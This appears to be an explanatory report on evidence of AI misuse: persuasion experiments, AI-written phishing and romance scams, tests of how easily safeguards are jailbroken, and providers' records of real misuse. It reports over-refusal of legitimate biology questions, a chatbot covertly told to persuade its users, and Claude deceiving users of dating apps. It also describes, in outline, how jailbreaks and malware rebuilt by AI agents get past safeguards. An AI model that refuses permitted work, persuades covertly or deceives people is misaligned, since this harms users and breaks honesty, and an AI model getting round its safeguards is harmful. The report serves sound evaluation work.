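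The researchers also tested whether people would give away money, since stating an opinion in a survey costs nothing. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after chatting with AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also typing, whereas they usually talk to people in person.

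Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

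One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader scale combining three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), respectively.

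This result is compatible with the earlier experiments. The figure of 21 counts people who would switch sides in an imagined vote, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues report average movement on a scale from 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues also report that the open conversation moved people 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to about 12 points on the 0 to 100 scale, close to the 12.9 that AI achieved in the 2026 contest.

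The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even with these additions, 40% of its users never encountered it.

Limited reach explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered an argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If those people had changed their views as much as people in the open conversation did, the average effect would have been roughly 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so the covert messages must also have been much less persuasive to the people who encountered them.

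There are plausible reasons for this. The covert chatbot devoted a median of 54 words to basic income in the conversations where it came up, compared with 212 for the open one, and some participants had read those words weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation in the last 24 hours where the topic could have come up, the estimated effect of reading the argument was 0.14, about twice the figure for the whole study. These people were not a random group, but the result is consistent with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

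A smaller test before the main experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for half of them the chatbot had hidden instructions to be positive about social media. These instructions moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion in the main experiment, though on a different subject. Hidden persuasion can evidently work when people spend a whole conversation on the topic.

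The experiment simulates a company that quietly changes its chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not test. More forceful persuasion would carry a commercial risk, since even these restrained messages made users somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. The study is less informative about outsiders who run fake accounts, because they have no users of their own to lose.

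### Phishing and romance scams

Phishing emails trick people into opening a link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to the recipient. Researchers can test how well phishing works by sending harmless imitations and counting clicks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails written by people. GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using established psychological techniques reached 79%.

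A later experiment suggested that AI had caught up. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who expected targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each of them one of four kinds of message. Heiding and colleagues published the same click rates in a journal in June 2026.

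In a much larger test that year, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026).

| Kind of email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues (about 25 people each) | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing by people | 12% | 4.1% of 1,918 |
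| Ordinary phishing by AI | not tested | 3.7% of 1,735 |
| Targeted, by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% of 99 |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% of 3,310 |
| Personalised by AI, checked by a person | 56% | not tested |

The equal scores of 54% are weak evidence that AI matches an expert. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could differ by up to 28 points in either direction. The comparison also favoured AI, which researched each recipient, while the expert wrote one email for the whole group.

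In the German study, a researcher wrote an individual email to each of 100 people, using the same information the models had. These emails got more than twice as many clicks as the AI-written ones. But the models were small and ran on the researchers' own machines, and better models would probably narrow the gap.

Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate on emails. Part of this difference arose because personalised emails went only to staff with public information online, while most ordinary ones went to staff without any. They also sent ordinary emails to 600 people with such information, who clicked more often than those without it. Their click rates were about 6.8% for AI-written emails and 4.9% for human-written ones. Compared with this group, and counting only delivered emails, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 over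 AI-written emails and 2.1 over human-written ones.

The absolute rates don't transfer easily to other settings. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks. The researchers had also exempted their emails from the spam filter, although in a separate check it flagged only one of 3,949. After clicking, a victim would normally still have to enter a password or open a file before anything could be stolen.

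Each personalised email written by AI cost about three cents, so automation can be attractive even at a modest click rate. At 10%, each click would cost 30 cents. The human expert spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click. An attacker who wants one particular victim might still prefer the expert, but one who would accept any of several thousand has good reason to use AI.

Models can also help to detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. But they tested only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable in most offices.

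In romance-baiting scams, a scammer spends months building an emotional relationship with a victim, then steers them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an industry that relies on trafficked or coerced workers, each managing dozens of chats. In its experiment, participants trusted an AI partner more than a human one, and 46% did a task when the AI asked, compared with 18% when a human operator asked. The result suggests that AI could replace much of the labour these scams now need, although agreeing to a task in a study is far from handing over savings.

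### Whether text is the bottleneck

Many researchers doubt that better text will make influence campaigns much more effective, because campaigns also need distribution and attention. Williams and colleagues describe the Russian operation around the 2016 US election as employing 400 people and publishing almost 1,000 items a week at its height. It spread them through 470 pages, accounts and groups and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. A model could now write a week's output in very little time, but it would not supply the established accounts needed to spread it. Researchers still disagree about how much the operation achieved, even with that audience.

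Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) make a related argument that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive each message is. If a chatbot moves people by 12 points but only 1% of voters will talk to it about politics, the average shift across the electorate is 0.12 points. An advertisement that moves people by half a point and reaches half the electorate produces an average shift of 0.25 points, about twice as much.

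Few people seem to seek out political conversations with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

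Still, cheap text can also help with distribution. Fake accounts need profiles, posting histories and replies to one another, and Williams and colleagues found that models would write all of these. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each US election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations by text. A chatbot that contacts voters doesn't have to wait for them to bring up politics, though many voters may ignore it. A shift of one point could change the result of a close election.

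The argument is much weaker for fraud. A phisher already has the victim's email address and can profit even if nine in ten people ignore the message. Romance scammers do need to hold a victim's attention for months, but AI appears able to do this for them. Providers have already found both scammers and influence campaigns using their models.

None of these experiments placed AI-written posts on a live social network and counted how many people saw them, so the evidence that distribution limits influence campaigns is partly indirect. Velez and colleagues recommend that future tests measure both how often persuasive material reaches people and how well it persuades them. For covert campaigns, measuring reach would mean tracking how many real users see and reply to the fake accounts, which researchers can seldom do without data from the platforms.

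## Tests of the safeguards against misuse

Many of the tests described so far ran with safeguards off, so their results can far exceed what a member of the public could get from the model. A capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests adds less risk than its test scores suggest, so evaluators measure what a model can do separately from how much of that ability users can access. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the abilities of American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. It then tested safeguards on the versions that customers use.

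Tests of ability and tests of safeguards can rank models' misuse risk in opposite orders. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave hacking and biology tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind in ability but refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Someone planning an attack might therefore get more help from the less capable model.

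GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts developers' current safeguards into three levels. Developers build some safeguards into the model by removing hazardous material from the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests. Around the model, they control who gets access and monitor how people use it, often with separate programs that screen questions and answers. They also evaluate models before release, which helps them decide how strong the other safeguards should be. All of these layers apply when people use a model through the company's own service, but only the built-in safeguards apply when someone runs a downloaded copy.

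### Refusing the right questions

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that a model declines. It is misleading on its own, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Testers also need to count refusals of legitimate requests. Suppose 100 of every million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. For every million questions, it would block 99 dangerous ones and almost 10,000 legitimate ones.

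SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how often 52 models refused questions they should decline and how often they answered harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions: 249 that a model should refuse to answer for anyone, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless ones, some of them close to risky topics. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the questions it should have declined for the general public, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the lowest score was 75%. Most wrongful refusals involved questions close to dangerous topics, so SecureBio expects that developers can reduce them by better defining the boundary between harmless and dangerous questions.

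Results were less favourable on other questions. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) used legitimate biology questions meant for studying over-refusal. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. A wrongful-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the questions are to dangerous ones. Mahato also tested two systems built on Claude Opus with 104 pairs of questions, each pairing a harmless question with a hostile one. Both systems intervened more often on the hostile questions, but the results did not establish that either system stayed under a 20% limit for interventions on the harmless ones.

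Refusal rates also change without a new model. During the roughly three months in which SecureBio was finishing its work, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% after Google added a safeguard to its developer interface, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. The same model can also have different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, and recommends that developers report results, including wrongful refusals, for each major version they offer.

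### How hard safeguards are to defeat

A model's refusal rate for plain requests is weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker, so red-teamers also search for jailbreaks. By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones when every system fails, so AISI records how long its experts need to defeat each system's safeguards.

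An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to bypass those of another released six months later. A publicly known weakness was enough for the older model, while the newer one required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two models, and the time an expert takes depends partly on luck, so the factor of 40 is not a general rate of improvement in safeguards.

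Protection also varied between types of misuse and between systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, and AISI saw some malicious requests answered with no jailbreak at all. A company that reports only its results for biology may therefore make its safeguards against fraud or hacking look stronger than they are.

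More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks collected in a public contest, and found that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. The contest concerned AI agents, so the exact figure may not apply to questions about weapons, but the wide differences between recent systems support the same explanation.

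In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models. The estimated cost was under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, $58 was enough to cover every field tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

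That result is consistent with AISI's finding that every system had weaknesses, because FAR.AI combined well-known techniques automatically, whereas AISI's experts could invent new attacks and adapt them as they went. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor and says a model that passes is not certified secure. Its dollar figures assume an attacker who makes little effort and already has FAR.AI's tools. Expert time may not remain a stable measure either, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

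Another common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes such rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its own researchers write the tests, run them on new models and keep the questions private. In early December 2026 the tracker showed these rates for three models released the month before:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
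|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are the chances of success in a single attempt, and attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% after 24 attempts and 95% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a person who fails once may keep failing for the same reason or may learn from the failure. The developer may also notice the attempts and ban the account, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

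Gray Swan also runs public contests with cash prizes. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded, so skill evidently matters. The attack success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In an earlier contest with AISI, the most robust model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an attack success rate of 1.47%. But that rate is per chat, while the November rates are per message. Since one chat can contain many messages, comparing them doesn't show whether safeguards have improved.

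### What an answer is worth

A model's answer to a forbidden question may not be useful, because it may be wrong or too technical for the person who asked. CAISI's biology safeguard test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is accurate. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in the model's answers.

Researchers can't easily check the accuracy of weapons advice, so *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. The researchers made models refuse questions on these subjects, then applied eight existing jailbreaks. The jailbreaks got the models to answer, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. An attack success rate could therefore greatly overstate how much help an attacker gets.

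Jailbreaks appear to reduce performance less in newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% to 40% of its normal score, depending on the benchmark, while the stronger Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning, lost 0% to 25%. These losses are relative, so a 25% loss would take a model from 60% of questions correct to 45%. They are also averages over many jailbreaks, and an attacker would prefer the ones that lower the score least. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did normally.

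AISI likewise found that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Testers can therefore no longer assume that bypassing a model's safeguards makes its answers much less accurate.

### When anyone can download the model

Most safeguards depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them, screen their questions or ban them. They can also undo refusal training, often cheaply. If testers find a weakness in a closed model, the company can fix it for everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix or recall copies that people have already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

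A refusal score is weak evidence of how easily an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 can be misused. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 overtly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. SaferAI gave it similar practical tasks, which may be why it saw no refusals. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI treats all these results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because users can remove the refusals. In SecureBio's tests, even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions.

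The risk from an open-weight model therefore depends mainly on what it can do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models' hacking ability with that of earlier closed models. On individual tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The four-to-seven-month lag given earlier comes from these comparisons, and is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also lagged in tests.

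These estimates cover only hacking, and the figure for networks rests on few tests. AISI also made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models' lower price narrows the practical difference further, because an attacker could afford more attempts with them. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

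The lag also measures only what models can do, not what they will do for an attacker. If the safeguards on the leading closed models hold, the best open-weight model may already be the most helpful one available to an attacker. SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are free to download. That is true of abilities open models already have, but safeguards still matter for the newest abilities, which open models lack.

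Open weights also help defenders. Organisations can run the models privately and adapt them, and researchers can study them in ways a closed model doesn't allow. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

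### Removing hazardous training data

Developers could instead try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text about biological threats from the training data of language models. This reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects and preserved most of their other abilities. It was also much harder to teach these models the missing material later than to teach it to models with safeguards added after training.

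The protection has two weaknesses. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Retraining can also restore the lost knowledge cheaply. This took up to 10,000 training steps in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it would cost less than $100 in computing. An attacker would also need suitable data and the skill to use it, which some would not have.

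Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, tested the same safeguard on protein models. These models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and developers usually release them with open weights. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, though one family of viruses accounted for most of it.

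Further training on the filtered-out data restored the lost performance in every model. The cost rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest. Filtering is still worthwhile against people who would use a model without modifying it, and it barely affects ordinary uses. But it would not stop a competent group with access to the data if it were the only safeguard on an open model.

### The time that safeguards buy

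Even strong safeguards on closed models can't keep an ability from attackers indefinitely, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period from when defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do until that ability is widely available.

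Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping a capable model closed and well protected, which delays its spread, and by testing early enough to give defenders more warning. The buffer helps only if defenders use the time. Toner's examples include helping operators of power and water systems improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

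For hacking, the buffer may be only a few months. Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability came in April 2026, so if the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match it between August and November. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat such a large jump. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said in August that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting software flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. That delay adds little to a buffer of several months, and people who download the model can remove many of the controls.

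Weak safeguards on closed models can end the buffer even sooner. An attacker needs help from only one sufficiently capable model, so strong safeguards at two companies give defenders little time if a third offers a similar model with weak ones. FAR.AI's results suggest that defeating the safeguards on some leading models costs less than a new phone.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, for example if new techniques suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if essential services can't change their systems quickly enough. She would still rather use the available time than try to stop the spread permanently. As the computing power needed for a dangerous ability fell, a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and machines, and would become more intrusive and less effective.

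## Records of actual misuse

Most of the tests described so far rely on volunteers or simulated targets. The companies that run models also see real attempts to misuse them, and several publish what they find. Their reports describe hackers, propagandists and fraudsters using leading models for much of their daily work. The reports include few biological cases, and it isn't clear that anyone involved in those meant to cause harm.

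### How providers find misuse

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from automated detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then review what an account did and, where the evidence allows, work out who is behind it. The company bans the account, adjusts its safeguards and sometimes shares what it has learned with governments and other organisations.

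Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes a case that began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about a dangerous virus. Investigators then found a covert service for dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Another case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

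Identifying who owns an account is difficult because many users hide their location. Investigators combine account data with public records and with what users reveal in conversation. Three accounts that Anthropic links to Iranian propaganda bodies used foreign phone numbers, but their users repeatedly named their institutions and locations, and some of their documents carried official footers. Anthropic has only medium confidence that a contractor, rather than a government body, ran one Chinese surveillance operation.

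People who reveal this much about themselves are easier to catch and identify. Someone who used stolen credentials and never mentioned an employer might look like an ordinary customer in the logs.

### Why the cases are not a random sample

A case appears in a company's public reports only if the attacker used that company's model and the company noticed the misuse, investigated it and chose to publish it. Each step makes some kinds of misuse more likely to be reported than others. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has identified and "aren't typical misuse".

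Uneven detection can distort a company's records of misuse. Suppose 10,000 accounts commit fraud and 100 do worrying weapons research. The company watches for weapons research more closely, so it catches 40% of those accounts but only 2% of the fraudulent ones. Its records then contain 200 fraud accounts and 40 weapons accounts, a ratio of 5 to 1 when the true ratio is 100 to 1. If it publishes five cases of each, a reader might think they were equally common.

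Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to write malware and other attack tools. This larger set is a better guide to ordinary hacking misuse than a handful of striking cases, but it still covers only the people Anthropic caught, and a request for malware may be easier to recognise than a request to translate a stolen document.

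Companies also have a commercial interest in reports of misuse, which can embarrass a developer but can also advertise how powerful its models are and how carefully it monitors them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public. Google announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes a security product. These interests do not make the findings false, but outsiders can rarely see the conversations the findings are based on.

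### Three cases from September 2026

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means covertly copying a model's abilities into another model. For its hacking cases, the company tries to measure uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it. It considers each operation's speed, scale and depth.

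Records of actual misuse have no comparison group, unlike trials that measure uplift. Investigators see what an attacker did with Claude and have to estimate what the same attacker would have done without it. The estimate may be reasonable when one person does in hours what used to take a team weeks, but investigators can't use it to separate the model's contribution from the attacker's skill or from other software.

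The main hacking case concerns a Russian-speaking group whose behaviour matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. The group used Claude at every stage, from choosing whom to approach to sorting the stolen data. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. People still chose the targets. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", defenders can no longer count on a new detection rule to slow such a group for long.

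Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026. Its description supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but Anthropic cites it for the method, not for what Claude added.

In the influence case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that appears to have sold its services to clients with opposing politics. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Hardly anyone else seems to have read them. Anthropic put the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which rates reach from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. The Central African radio operation reached Category Four because a real station broadcast the material every day.

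That contrast supports the view that influence campaigns struggle more to reach an audience than to write content. But Anthropic often intervened before an operation had time to build an audience, so early bans may have caused some of the failures.

The fraud case involved a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps, told users that everyone on them was human, and charged them to keep talking. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 characters played by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 per person. Experiments had suggested that AI could replace much of the labour in romance scams, and here it evidently did, although the studio still hired people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do.

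Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, even when users disclosed serious illness or distress. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the deception was visible only across the whole business. Testing a model's refusals one request at a time would miss this kind of misuse.

### The five biological cases

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. All five cases involve working scientists, and in each, someone had bypassed the company's regional restrictions or concealed who was using Claude.

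| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Did biological safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Helped edit later research documents | They blocked the original grant application, but not the later editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | They kept the work on older, weaker models |
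| How pox viruses evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | No |
| Venom molecules, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Helped build a collection and a program to improve the molecules | Largely not |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with design and progress reports | Largely not |

Several of these projects had clear medical uses. The pox virus application, for example, proposed to show that removing a gene would make a virus weaker. Anthropic included it because the same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger. The bird flu work worried the company more, because it involved changes associated with spread between mammals and the researcher probably had access to the virus. Anthropic judged that Claude's help with this work was limited and mostly clerical.

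The scientists' intentions are unknown. Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and it doesn't name the institutions or countries, partly to protect the people involved. Some details look suspicious. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. But scientists also hide their location because a service is unavailable where they live, and they may keep a report vague to protect unpublished results.

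Anthropic adds that scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The warning is fair, but it makes the evidence harder to weigh, because an innocent explanation is then equally consistent with a weapons programme and ordinary science. Only information from outside the conversations, such as who paid for the work and what the laboratory did with the results, could distinguish the two.

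Anthropic describes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do dual-use work, not as evidence that Claude is now helping to bring about a biological attack. Its review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The Reuters report, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026), opens by stating that Anthropic broke up attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic does not claim.

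The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them, and that there is no longer any doubt that some actors will try to misuse AI. That is plainly right for hacking and fraud. The evidence is weaker for biology, where it shows determined efforts to access models for risky research but doesn't show that anyone wanted to cause harm. The article also describes Anthropic's disruption of every case as encouraging. But the operator in the chikungunya case was back within days, and the covert service began sending sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

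### The 2025 espionage campaign

A November 2025 report from Anthropic had attracted more attention, and more doubt. It described a hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the report's central finding was that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps and moved from one to the next autonomously. If so, a small number of people could run a large campaign.

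Some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation, as AI CERTs also reports. This objection is serious because only Anthropic had the full record of what Claude did, and a figure of 90% depends on how investigators count steps. If 90 of an attack's 100 steps are routine scans and the other 10 are the choices that decide whether it succeeds, a model could perform 90% of the steps but contribute much less than 90% of the skill.

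Anthropic has since reported that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigates, including lone individuals, and that anyone can download software that reproduces much of it. This report comes from the same company, so it doesn't meet the demand for independent evidence. But Anthropic also published technical traces, such as web domains and network addresses, for many of its 2026 hacking cases. Other defenders can look for these traces in their own records to confirm that an attack took place, though the traces usually can't show how much of it a model did.

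Google provides better support, since it sees attacks from the victim's side as well as through its own model. According to CyberInsider, Google's report for the third quarter of 2026 draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business, and on its tracking of attackers and its platform defences. In one case, a criminal took under six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details, using a team of AI agents. This evidence makes it much easier to believe the general claim that attackers now delegate whole operations to AI, though it doesn't verify the 2025 campaign itself.

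### What other companies report

Google's reports also describe rapid change in how attackers use AI. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that in late 2025 attackers were becoming more productive at research, writing deceptive messages and developing malware. By May, Google was describing use on an "industrial scale", and the November edition describes a move from basic prompting to what Google calls "autonomous multi-agent frameworks". The company's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was offering an informed assumption rather than a count when he told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", as quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

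OpenAI's reports deal more with scams and propaganda, and they tend to show AI as one tool among several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, reports that attackers mostly fitted AI into their existing routines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, emphasizes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts and may use different companies' models at different stages. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* links the operation to romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation.

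The difference from Anthropic's accounts may be partly due to timing, since models became much better at working alone during 2026. It may also reflect what people use each company's products for and which cases each company finds interesting enough to publish.

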